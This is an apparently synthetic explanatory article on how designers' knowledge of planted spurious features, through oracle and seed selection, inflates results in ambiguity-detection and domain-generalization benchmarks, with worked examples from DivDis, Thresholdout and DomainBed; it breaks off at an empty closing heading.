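# How designers' knowledge of a planted spurious feature leaks into tests of ambiguity detection

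## What is being tested, and what counts as leakage?

Underspecification occurs when several rules fit a learning system's training data equally well but would act differently on new inputs. All of these rules pass the usual check on a trained model, which measures accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data but new to the model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applied the term to whole training pipelines that can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance, and found the problem in medical imaging, language processing and genomics.

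Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give chest X-rays as a natural case. Many images of patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show a thin drain, because doctors use one to treat the condition. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) can score well on such images by finding the drain, but it then does worse on untreated patients, the ones it is meant for.

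Nobody can be sure how many rules compete in found data like these, or which ones, so researchers who want to know whether a system can detect underspecification usually build it in. They choose an intended feature, which the system should follow, and plant a spurious feature that matches it during training but diverges from it later. This gives the test a known answer, but the people who tune the system, assemble its data and score it also know that answer.

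### A classifier for cows and camels

Lee and colleagues explain their method, DivDis, with a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels. Every cow in its training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both fit the photographs perfectly. The two rules disagree about a cow in the desert, which the background rule labels a camel.

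The labelled training photographs are the source data. The target data come from a different distribution, in which the two features no longer always occur together, so some cows stand on sand. DivDis trains on the target photographs without their labels, since the correct label for even one cow in the desert would reveal the intended feature. Its network has several heads, which are output classifiers built on shared layers, and each head represents one candidate rule. The training loss pushes all heads to fit the source labels but to give different predictions on the target photographs. A method's hypothesis space is the set of rules available to it.

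Animal and background are completely correlated here, because they agree on every training example. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measure this with a "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which the spurious rule gives the correct label. A ratio of 1 means complete correlation; in a balanced two-class task, 0.5 means that the spurious rule is no better than chance. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, instead use the mix rate, the share of target inputs on which the candidate features disagree. If a quarter of the target animals appear against the wrong background, the spurious ratio there is 0.75 and the mix rate is 0.25.

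Much of the work on spurious features deals with incomplete correlation, where the feature and the label don't match in some training examples. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has 4,795 training images, 240 of which show a bird on the wrong background. Methods such as Group DRO and JTT depend on these exceptions because they give them more weight. Lee and colleagues deleted the exceptions to create Waterbirds-CC, a version with complete correlation, and compared methods by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where a model does worst.

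Ordinary training that minimizes average error, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), reached 7.0% accuracy on its worst group. Guessing would give 50%, so this is the kind of result we would expect from a model that had learned the background. JTT reached 26.5% and Group DRO 47.1%. DivDis reached 82.4%, using unlabelled target images and 16 target labels.

### Why source data cannot settle the choice

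Lee and colleagues state the difficulty in terms of a set of rules. Let F be the hypothesis space and L(f) the expected error of a rule f on the source distribution. The ε-optimal set is

Fε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }

For small ε, the set consists of all the rules that do well on new photographs from the source distribution. When animal and background are completely correlated, the animal rule and the background rule both have zero error, so both belong to the set even at ε = 0.

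If error is the share of inputs that a rule gets wrong, any two rules in the set disagree on at most 2ε of the source inputs, because each is wrong on at most ε of them and at least one is wrong wherever they disagree. At ε = 0 they agree on essentially every source input. They therefore get the same score on any test of their predictions on source data, whether training or held-out, and collecting more of the same data would not distinguish them. In the original Waterbirds, by contrast, a rule that uses only the background gets 240 of 4,795 training images wrong, or about 5%. The set excludes that rule when ε is below this error rate, and held-out source data can reveal the rule's errors.

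Collecting source data from several places does not by itself solve the problem. Invariant learning looks for features whose relation to the label stays stable across training environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that if the spurious feature does not vary distinguishably across those environments, the intended features can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data. For example, photographs of cows from ten farms would not help a model separate cows from pasture if every farm had green pastures.

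The argument covers only predictions, and inspecting the model can reveal differences that its predictions don't show. Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the image regions behind a prediction, may show that one head responds to the animal and another to the grass although both output "cow". Lee and colleagues tried this on MNIST-CIFAR, a set of images that each join a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. They needed only one source image to choose the right head. The heat map showed which feature each head used, but the researchers could choose between the heads only because they knew that the vehicle was the intended feature.

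### Noticing, recovering and picking

Success on the cow-and-camel problem can mean that the system signalled an ambiguity, that it produced both candidate rules, or that it ended up with the animal rule. These outcomes require quite different information, but papers often report all three as "robustness" or "out-of-distribution generalization".

To notice ambiguity, a method only has to signal that more than one rule fits and that the choice between them matters. This requires no labels beyond the source labels, but it does require more than one candidate rule and some inputs on which the candidates differ. A single model's confidence is a poor substitute. For example, a classifier that relies on the background would confidently label a cow in the desert as a camel. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows why with a two-feature toy problem. Once a model has learned the spurious correlation,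 its uncertainty estimates carry the same error, and it is highly confident on points that it gets wrong. If the model's uncertainty determines which points get labeled, the labels go to points that it already classifies correctly, and it learns little.

A system can also report ambiguity too often. One that always reported it would be right on every planted benchmark but useless elsewhere. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) define the degree of underspecification as the fraction of the hypothesis space, by volume, occupied by the largest subset whose members all have low training and validation error but make distinct predictions on data from outside the training distribution. They count only natural inputs, such as photographs among all possible grids of pixels, because without that limit virtually every model would be severely underspecified. Someone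 therefore has to decide which disagreements matter.

Lee and colleagues expect their heads to agree where only one function fits the training data, which would make disagreement between heads a usable signal of ambiguity. However, their main benchmark scores measure the accuracy of the chosen head, so correctly reporting "ambiguous" does not raise the score.

A model recovers the candidate rules when one of its heads classifies by the animal and another by the background. Daniels and colleagues call this diverse generalization and distinguish it from concept extrapolation, their term for reproducing the intended concept on target data. Methods for recovering the candidates usually use unlabelled target data. Lee and colleagues treat two rules as equivalent if they agree on every target photograph, so they can compare rules by comparing finite lists of predictions.

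Twenty ambiguous photographs and two classes still allow about a million labellings, and a flexible enough network can produce any of them while fitting the source data. Benoit and colleagues prove that disagreement between heads is not enough to solve this. For n target inputs, there is always a set of 2n − 1 rules in which each pair agrees on at most half of the inputs and no rule does better than guessing. Recovery therefore also needs a bias towards the sort of rule that people have in mind, for instance from the network's architecture or its pretraining.

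With such a bias, recovery can work very well. Teney and colleagues used collages of four image tiles, all four matching the label in training, and four test sets in which only one tile still did. An ERM model relied on the digit tile and guessed on the other three test sets, for an average accuracy of 62.5%. With their method, taking the best of eight models for each test set gave 84.8%, against 85.5% for models trained on the test distributions themselves. This is good evidence that the candidates were among the eight models, but it doesn't show that the method can pick one. Teney and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they deliberately assume perfect selection so that they can evaluate learning separately from selection.

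Picking the intended rule requires information from outside the source data. With two candidates, that information is a single bit. On MNIST-CIFAR, Lee and colleagues needed only one target label, provided it was for an image on which the heads disagreed strongly. The choice is harder with real data. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for tumour detection, Teney and colleagues found that the best model for one group of unseen hospitals was typically not the best for another. A small labelled sample from the relevant hospitals largely solved this problem, since accuracy on 1% of the test data (fewer than 1,000 images) had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the test set.

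An assumption can sometimes replace the labels. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes that "spurious means surprising", that is, that the spurious factor is independent of the task in broad pretraining data. When the two become correlated in the fine-tuning data, the spurious factor produces the larger gradient, which the method uses to identify it. Because the assumption is explicit, a reader can check it against a particular case. It would probably fail for cows and grass, since a large share of all cow photographs show cows standing on grass.

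### Leakage and declared supervision

Even one bit of the designer's knowledge can turn a failure into a complete success if it reaches the system. Leakage here means undeclared use, anywhere in an experiment, of knowledge about the intended or spurious feature that the tested system is supposed to lack. This includes uses that don't touch the training data, such as when a researcher runs fifty versions and keeps the one that handles desert cows.

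A method can also use the same kind of knowledge openly, as declared supervision. DivDis uses target labels to choose a head, 16 of them in most experiments. Lee and colleagues also vary the number from 4 to 128 and give two fine-tuning baselines the same number of target examples. Readers therefore know how much supervision was used, even if they find it too much for a given application.

The same distinction applies to agents, where the competing rules are goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that lead to indistinguishable behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes no prior knowledge of the wrong goal, or of the levels (configurations of the environment) that tell the goals apart. It does assume that the agent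 can train in those levels once the method has found them, and that a reliable reward for the true goal is available there. These are strong assumptions but not leakage, though the paper concedes that real reward functions may be wrong in just such corner cases.

Whether a use of knowledge is fair also depends on the claim. When Daniels and colleagues score their ensembles, they use labelled test data to assign heads to features. This is a sound way to show that one of the heads follows the intended feature. It would not show that the system had found the intended goal, because the scorer, rather than the system, picks the head.

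The effect of knowing the spurious feature can become clear when that knowledge is missing. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared corrections based on true labels for the spurious feature with corrections based on labels from SpRAy, an automatic detection tool. With the SpRAy labels on one dataset, Follicles, validation scores were no longer meaningfully related to test scores, and choosing a model by them became about as arbitrary as a random draw. SpRAy may have found a different spurious feature, but nobody could check without true labels for that feature.

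Designers' knowledge of the planted feature can leak into a result in five ways. The researchers themselves disclosed every example below, so the examples are meant as illustrations, not accusations.

- Tuning and checkpoint choice: experimenters keep the settings and the stage of training that do best on labelled target data, a practice that Daniels and colleagues attribute to earlier disagreement-based methods.
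- Composition of the unlabelled data: experimenters decide how often the features come apart, as Lee and colleagues did when they sampled X-rays with and without a drain at a ratio of 1:1.
- The hypothesis space: experimenters provide as many heads, or exactly those candidate goals, as they have planted features, and Lee and colleagues call the correct number of heads "crucial" on the four-tile collages.
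- The threshold for raising an alarm: experimenters set the level of disagreement that counts as ambiguity after seeing where the features conflict, much as Daniels and colleagues used the true mix rate and test performance to set a cut-off in their procedure for estimating that rate.
- The matching of heads to features at scoring time: experimenters look up which head fits the intended feature best and report its accuracy as the accuracy of the system.

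## How can choosing settings on labelled target data create a result?

Suppose researchers try a method under 20 settings and report the one that scores best on labelled target data. Its score will usually be higher than a typical setting's, which can happen for two reasons. In selection by luck, the winning setting happens to suit the photographs in the target set and would do no better than the others on new ones. In selection by steering, the winning setting does make the network follow the intended feature, but the researchers used the target labels to find it. An advantage due to luck disappears on new target data, while one due to steering remains, so a paper can rule out luck and still be wrong about what its method does.

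### Selection by luck

Suppose a detector is meant to flag photographs in which the animal and the background point to different answers, but it has learned nothing, so it is right half the time. On 100 labelled target photographs, its expected score is 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

Now the researchers score it under 20 independent settings, none of which helps. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting should score about 50 + 1.87 × 5 = 59%. With 1,000 target photographs, the standard deviation falls to 1.6 points and the best score to about 53%. If the researchers then test the best setting on photographs they didn't use to choose it, its expected score is 50% again.

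Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured the same effect in real networks. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, changing only the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. Average accuracy was 94.42%, but some runs passed 95%, apparently making over a tenth fewer errors than average. Jordan then split the test set in half and ranked the runs on one half. The top quarter did only 0.02% better than average on the other half, so almost all of their lead on the first half was luck.

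### Selection by steering

For steering, suppose that each run learns either the background rule or the animal rule, and that the probability of learning the animal rule is 0.1. Suppose also that the two features conflict on half of the target photographs. A run that learns the background rule then scores 50% on target data, a run that learns the animal rule scores 100%, and the average over runs is 55%.

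The probability that at least one of 20 runs follows the animal is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. The researchers need very few labels to find it. Ten randomly chosen target photographs include at least one conflict 99.9% of the time, and one conflict is enough to tell an animal run from a background run. If they keep the best run, its expected accuracy is 0.88 × 100 + 0.12 × 50 = 94%, and the result will hold on fresh target photographs because the winner classifies by the animal.

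Training picked the animal in one run out of ten, and the researchers resolved the ambiguity themselves when they chose which run to keep. A reader would nevertheless take the 94% to mean that the method resolves it. Anyone who used the method without target labels would get 55% on average. If a baseline has the same one-in-ten chance but the researchers run it only once, the method will appear 39 points better on average, even though the two are equally good. The procedure would be fine if the paper reported all 20 runs and counted the labels as supervision, as Lee and colleagues do for DivDis.

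Real training runs can split this way. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. In the training questions, a linear rule (move the first auxiliary verb to the front) and a hierarchical rule (move the main clause's auxiliary) gave the same answer. The rules gave different answers on the target sentences, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't". All models scored 100% on held-out source sentences. On the target sentences, every run whose behaviour had stabilised ended at either 100% or 0%, and for some mixtures of training data, both outcomes occurred among the 50 seeds.

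Training data can be ambiguous without being designed that way. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Across the runs, accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that runs that used syntax and runs that matched words lay in separate basins of the loss landscape, which suggests that they had learned different solutions, not just more or less accurate versions of the same one.

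Settings can change the probability that a run succeeds. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) found that one architecture's accuracy on an ambiguous grammar task ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across runs that differed only in their seed. The learning rate and the size of the hidden layer also seemed to affect which way models generalized. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, show a change in the probability of success more clearly, though for a skill rather than an ambiguity. They reset the last layers of a small language model 80 times and retrained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. Above 20%, all runs scored at about the guessing rate or better.

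How a result was steered affects which checks can reveal it. If the researchers picked a lucky seed, retraining with new seeds brings the success rate back to one in ten. If they tuned the learning rate until nine runs in ten followed the animal, retraining and fresh photographs will both confirm the result. Researchers would need to test a different planted feature to learn whether the setting helps with ambiguity in general or only favours animals over backgrounds.

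### Telling the two apart

Jordan's split-half comparison can also reveal steering, since real differences between runs should appear on both halves of a target set. He found such differences when he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. Runs that did well on validation data also tended to do well on test data. With the smaller version, the 15% of seeds that did best on validation data gained just 0.09% on the test set.

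*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* uses a permutation test for the same purpose. The test compares the spread of accuracy among runs with the spread expected if errors fell on the runs at random. For one image classifier, the spread on ordinary ImageNet photographs was consistent with chance (p = 0.203). On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, the spread was too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.002). Jordan likewise found that the variance from real differences between runs was at least six times as large on three shifted image sets as on the standard ImageNet validation set.

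These natural shifts leave less room for steering than a planted feature does. Jordan estimated that the real differences between runs on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, have a standard deviation of 0.257 points, so the best of 20 runs would gain about half a point. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of natural distribution shifts, found about as much variation between runs on target data as on source data (average standard deviations of 2.6% and 2.0%, leaving out two datasets scored on small subgroups). It suggests this may be because each dataset has several training domains and a validation set from outside the training distribution. When a planted feature correlates completely with the label, the training data lack the variety that might keep variation on target data close to that on source data.

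Choosing a seed by its accuracy on labelled target data can substantially raise a method's score. On a synthetic dataset with a planted spurious feature in Mahajan, Tople and Sharma's *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2021), ERM averaged 57.6% on target data over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, while its accuracy on source data barely varied. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of ten seeds would reach about 68%, which is higher than the averages of seven of the eight other methods compared. Mahajan and colleagues report averages, so their ranking avoids this problem. For medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulates how variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

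### How much information the choice carries

A choice among 20 settings carries at most log₂(20), or about 4.3, bits of information about the target labels, however many labels the researchers used to make it. A choice between two heads carries at most one bit.

Small numbers like these do limit the effect of luck. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain why in terms of description length in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). If k bits describe everything an analyst has learned from a dataset, that information can lead to at most 2ᵏ different choices of the next analysis, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be on fresh data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single classifier fixed in advance has less than a 0.08% chance of scoring 6 or more percentage points above its true accuracy on 1,000 photographs. For the best of 20 classifiers,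 the bound is 20 times as large, about 1.5%. The mutual information between the data and the result of the analysis also limits expected overfitting, which *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) credits Russo and Zou with showing.

The same few bits put no useful limit on steering, because the ambiguity between animal and background is only one bit. The table applies the two worked examples to different numbers of runs. The steering columns assume that the target labels identify an animal run whenever there is one.

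| Runs compared | Luck: expected best score on 100 labels | Luck: expected best score on 1,000 labels | Steering: probability of at least one animal run | Steering: expected accuracy on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.10 | 55.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 50.9% | 0.19 | 59.5% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% | 0.41 | 70.5% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 53.0% | 0.88 | 93.9% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% | over 0.99 | 100.0% |

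The gain from luck grows very slowly with the number of runs, roughly with the square root of its logarithm, and shrinks as the target set grows. More target labels don't reduce steering, which raises expected accuracy by more than 15 points with only five runs. If a method already offers one animal head and one background head, a single query is enough to choose between them. Selecting models by their performance on labelled data from the test distribution is called oracle selection. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) caps it at 20 queries per algorithm, and such a cap therefore limits luck much more than steering.

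### Choices that do not look like tuning

Researchers can easily make the same kind of selection without a hyperparameter search, by stopping training early. Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps over 300,000 steps, which gives 150 candidates per run, or about 7.2 bits. In some of their runs, accuracy on target sentences rose and fell throughout training while source accuracy stayed flat. Stopping such a run at its peak target accuracy would select a checkpoint that mostly followed the hierarchical rule, which source accuracy could not have identified.

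A team that copies its hyperparameters from earlier work may never look at a target label while tuning, but if the earlier team chose those settings by accuracy on the same planted feature, the new result still depends on that choice. Qin and colleagues took their settings from earlier studies of the same type of grammar task. This hardly affects their conclusions, because they compare different training data under the same settings. It would matter more for a claim that such models find the hierarchical rule unaided, and readers would then need to know how the earlier studies chose their settings.

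Discarding runs has the same effect as picking the best one. In the cow-and-camel example, a researcher who dismisses the background runs as "failed training" and averages the rest will report 100%. Zhao and colleagues also average only the successful runs, which they define as those above 20% accuracy on an addition task, but they plot the share of successful runs next to the average. Without that share, a method that works one time in ten would look the same as one that always works.

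Redesign is the hardest to count, because there is no list of alternatives from which to calculate the bits. Suppose the two heads of a new method disagree about the brightness of the photographs, and the researchers notice this because neither head does well on desert cows. They add random changes of brightness to the training data, and the heads then split into animal and background. The final paper may describe one method with one setting, and the brightness step may look like ordinary data augmentation, but the researchers added it because they knew which two features the heads should find. The same thing can happen with the threshold at which a system raises an alarm.

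### What a reusable holdout can repair

Dwork and colleagues call this kind of reuse adaptive, because earlier results on a dataset influence which analysis comes next. Their examples include hyperparameter tuning, checks on when to stop training, and decisions the analyst makes along the way.

They used an experiment on pure noise to show how much adaptive reuse can inflate accuracy by chance. They generated 10,000 random variables and random labels, with 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 as a holdout set. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough in both sets, combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in training into a classifier, and scored it on the same holdout set. The reported accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. By the calculation used earlier, the best of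 20 independent settings would score only about 51% on a holdout set of this size. The excess was much larger here because the analyst had checked every variable against the holdout set and then added up small errors in the same direction.

Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, keeps the holdout set out of the analyst's hands and answers queries about it. A query might ask for the accuracy of a particular classifier. The algorithm works as follows:

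1. It computes the classifier's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the holdout accuracy is close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added and reduces a fixed budget, B, by one.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

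For a holdout set of n examples, the number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as fewer than roughly n² of them count against the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, treats that quadratic limit as a weakness. Within these limits, every answer is close to the true accuracy with high probability, even if the analyst bases each query on all the previous answers. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout used a threshold of 4 points and estimated the classifier's accuracy to within about 4 points. Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover this practical demonstration.

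Thresholdout can therefore prevent chance overfitting to a target set through many rounds of tuning and redesign. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention such noise as an alternative to their cap on queries. But Thresholdout guarantees only that a reported accuracy is close to the true accuracy on the distribution the holdout set came from, and a steered result meets that condition.

The cow-and-camel runs show why. The theorem allows the source photographs to serve as the training set and the target photographs as the holdout set. A background run scores 100% on source data and 50% on target data, so Thresholdout returns a figure near 50% and deducts one unit from the budget. An animal run scores 100% on both, so Thresholdout returns 100% and deducts nothing. Both answers are accurate, and together they identify the run to keep. Noise would have to be about as large as the 50-point gap to hide the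 difference, and it would then also hide the effect the experiment is meant to measure. The Generic Holdout answers each query with only yes or no, but a single yes is enough to choose between two heads.

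## What happened to domain-generalization gains when the selection rules were fixed?

In domain generalization, researchers train a model on several datasets collected under different conditions, called domains, and test it on a domain it has never seen. For example, they might train a classifier on photographs, paintings and cartoons and test it on sketches. The training data is labelled and includes nothing from the test domain, not even unlabelled images.

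Researchers had been publishing new domain-generalization algorithms every year, often with better scores than ERM. But some didn't explain how they had chosen their settings, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz pointed out that the test data could have influenced those choices. To compare the algorithms fairly, they built DomainBed, a testbed that tunes every algorithm in the same way and selects models by three different rules. Their results show how much of an algorithm's advantage depends on the rule.

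### The DomainBed study

The first version of the study, from July 2020, compared nine algorithms, including ERM, on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each domain of a dataset in turn as the test domain. For every algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings and applied each selection rule to the results. They repeated the whole study twice with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so that the error bars would reflect luck in the hyperparameter search. They trained 45,900 networks in total. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2021 covered fourteen algorithms and 58,000 models.

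Five of the datasets have domains that arose naturally. PACS, for instance, consists of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita of wildlife pictures from cameras at four locations. The other two are synthetic variants of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST rotates the digits by a different angle in each domain, and Colored MNIST gives them a colour that correlates with the label.

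Each selection rule relies on a different assumption about the test domain:

- Training-domain validation: researchers set aside 20% of each training domain, pool these images, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that test examples follow a similar distribution to training examples.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation: for each setting, researchers train one model per training domain, leaving that domain out, and measure the model's accuracy on it. They retrain the setting with the best average on all the training domains. This assumes that training and test domains come from a common distribution over domains.
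- Test-domain validation (oracle selection): researchers keep the model with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the test domain. This needs no assumption about how the domains are related, but it uses labels that the method is supposed to do without.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included oracle selection to evaluate algorithms that lack a selection method of their own, but they did not consider it a valid way to benchmark algorithms. They applied it only to the final checkpoint of each run. They also tried limiting the number of labelled test images instead of the number of queries, but the results varied too much to be useful.

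The table shows accuracy averaged over all seven datasets. CORAL and MMD, the strongest competitors, train a network to produce features with similar statistics in every domain.

| Selection rule | ERM, 2020 | Best other algorithm, 2020 | ERM, 2021 | Best other algorithm, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 66.6% | 67.5% (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 63.2% | 65.0% (CORAL) |
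| Oracle selection | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 68.7% | 69.2% (CORAL) |

In the 2020 version, no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any of the rules. The 2021 paper repeats this claim, but in its table CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out. According to the paper, no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level, although a test based on three repetitions would probably miss small differences. One simple explanation for the close scores is that many of the algorithms add a penalty to ERM, so they behave like ERM when the penalty's weight is close to zero.

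The choice of selection rule made more difference than the choice of algorithm. In the 2020 results, ERM's average accuracy ranged from 63.8% to 68.9% depending on the rule. If someone tuned ERM by oracle selection, published it under a new name, and compared it with ERM tuned by training-domain validation, it would appear 1.9 points better, about twice the largest lead any algorithm had over ERM in those results. Most of this difference comes from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, where oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy by 6.5 and 5.5 points. It raised accuracy by at most 1.4 points on any other dataset.

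### How Colored MNIST works

Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets with a planted feature that competes with the intended one. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced it in 2019 together with invariant risk minimization (IRM), an algorithm designed to ignore such features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were two of the four authors of that work, so here they were testing their own method. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, give a clear description of the dataset, which researchers build in three steps:

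1. They group the digits into two classes, so that each image has a label of 0 or 1.
2. They flip the labels of a random 25% of the images. The shape of the digit then predicts the label only 75% of the time, so no rule that ignores colour can be expected to do better than 75%.
3. They colour each digit red or green. The colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the last. DomainBed calls these domains +90%, +80% and −90%.

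The task's difficulty depends on which domain is used for testing. When +90% is the test domain, the training domains are +80% and −90%. Colour then matches the label in 45% of the pooled training images, which makes it almost useless, so ERM learns the shapes. With training-domain validation, ERM scored 72.7% when tested on +90% and 73.2% when tested on +80%, close to the 75% ceiling.

When the test domain is −90%, colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled training images and shape in only 75%. ERM therefore learns colour and scores 10.0%, as expected of a model that uses only colour. Its 52.0% average on Colored MNIST combines near-ceiling scores on the other two domains with this failure.

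### How invariant risk minimization is meant to help

IRM looks for a representation of the images, φ, for which the same linear classifier, w, is the best one in every training domain. In practice, researchers minimize a loss of the form

Σd [ Rd(w, φ) + λ · Pd(w, φ) ]

where Rd is the error in domain d, Pd measures how far w is from the best classifier for that domain, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

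A logistic classifier that uses only colour fits the +90% domain best with a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 and the +80% domain best with a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4. No single weight is best in both, so a representation based on colour is penalised. For shape, the best weight is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.1 in both domains, so there is no penalty. If λ is large enough, the model should stop using colour even though colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

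The right value of λ isn't known in advance. DomainBed drew it at random between 0.1 and 100,000, and drew the number of training steps before the penalty takes full effect between 1 and 10,000. Some of these settings make IRM almost identical to ERM, while others make it follow shape or may prevent it from learning much. The selection rule determines which of these models gets reported as "IRM".

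### The same runs under different rules

The table compares IRM with ERM on Colored MNIST, with the average over all three test domains next to the accuracy on −90% alone.

| Selection rule | Version | IRM, average | ERM, average | IRM, −90% domain | ERM, −90% domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 2020 | 51.8% | 52.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Training-domain validation | 2021 | 52.0% | 51.5% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
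| Leave-one-domain-out | 2020 | 36.3% | 34.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 2021 | 40.3% | 36.7% | 23.1% | 10.0% |
| Oracle selection | 2020 | 70.2% | 58.5% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| Oracle selection | 2021 | 67.7% | 57.8% | 58.5% | 28.7% |

With oracle selection, IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points in 2020 and 9.9 points in 2021. With training-domain validation, the lead disappeared. The −90% domain accounts for the entire lead under oracle selection. IRM led there by 35.2 points in 2020, which adds 11.7 points to the average over three domains.

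Training-domain validation and oracle selection were applied to the same 20 runs, so differences in training cannot explain the gap between their results. Some IRM runs had largely learned to ignore colour, but training-domain validation did not select them. On the pooled validation images, a perfect shape rule scores 75% and a colour rule scores 85%, so this method favours models that rely on colour, and these fail on the −90% domain.

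Lucky selection can't explain the gap either, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models on 20% of the test domain's images and scored them on the other 80%. Using test-domain images steered the selection toward models that did better on that domain, and 20 queries were enough to produce this effect.

Leave-one-domain-out also favours the colour rule over the shape rule when −90% is the test domain, even though it tests each setting on an unseen domain. The only domains left are +90% and +80%, and a colour rule learned in either one works well in the other, averaging 85%. IRM is at a particular disadvantage because, with one domain set aside for testing and another for validation, it has only one left for training and no second domain to compare it with.

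On the other two test domains, the rule makes the results worse. Suppose +90% is the test domain. A model trained on +80% alone learns colour and scores 10% on −90%, and a model trained on −90% alone learns the reverse association and scores 20% on +80%. A setting under which the model learns nothing scores 50% in both cases, so it looks best. This probably explains why ERM's accuracy on +90% and +80% fell from about 73% to about 50% in the 2021 study. The rule's assumption fails because the sign of the correlation differs between domains, and two training domains are too few to show what a typical domain is like.

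IRM seems to offer a way to produce a model that mostly follows the intended feature, but not a way to recognise one. With oracle selection, it reached 65.2% on −90% in 2020. ERM reached only about 30% even with oracle selection, below the 50% expected from guessing, so none of its settings seem to have produced a model that relied mainly on shape. Other algorithms behaved similarly to IRM in 2021. With oracle selection, VREx, which penalizes differences in error between domains, scored 55.2% on −90%, and MMD scored 50.6%. With training-domain validation, all fourteen algorithms scored between 9.8% and 10.5%.

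An average can also rise because an algorithm uses the spurious feature. With training-domain validation, an algorithm called ARM averaged 56.2% on Colored MNIST, 4.7 points above ERM. Its accuracy on the −90% domain was still only 10.2%, and the improvement came mainly from the +90% domain, where it scored 82.0%. A rule based on shape cannot be expected to exceed 75%, so ARM must have been using colour.

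Colored MNIST can change how an algorithm compares with others across the whole benchmark. In 2020, IRM averaged 69.2% over seven datasets with oracle selection, slightly above ERM's 68.9%. Without Colored MNIST, IRM would have been 1.8 points behind. The planted feature and access to test labels together made IRM look like a small general improvement.

### Limits of the comparison

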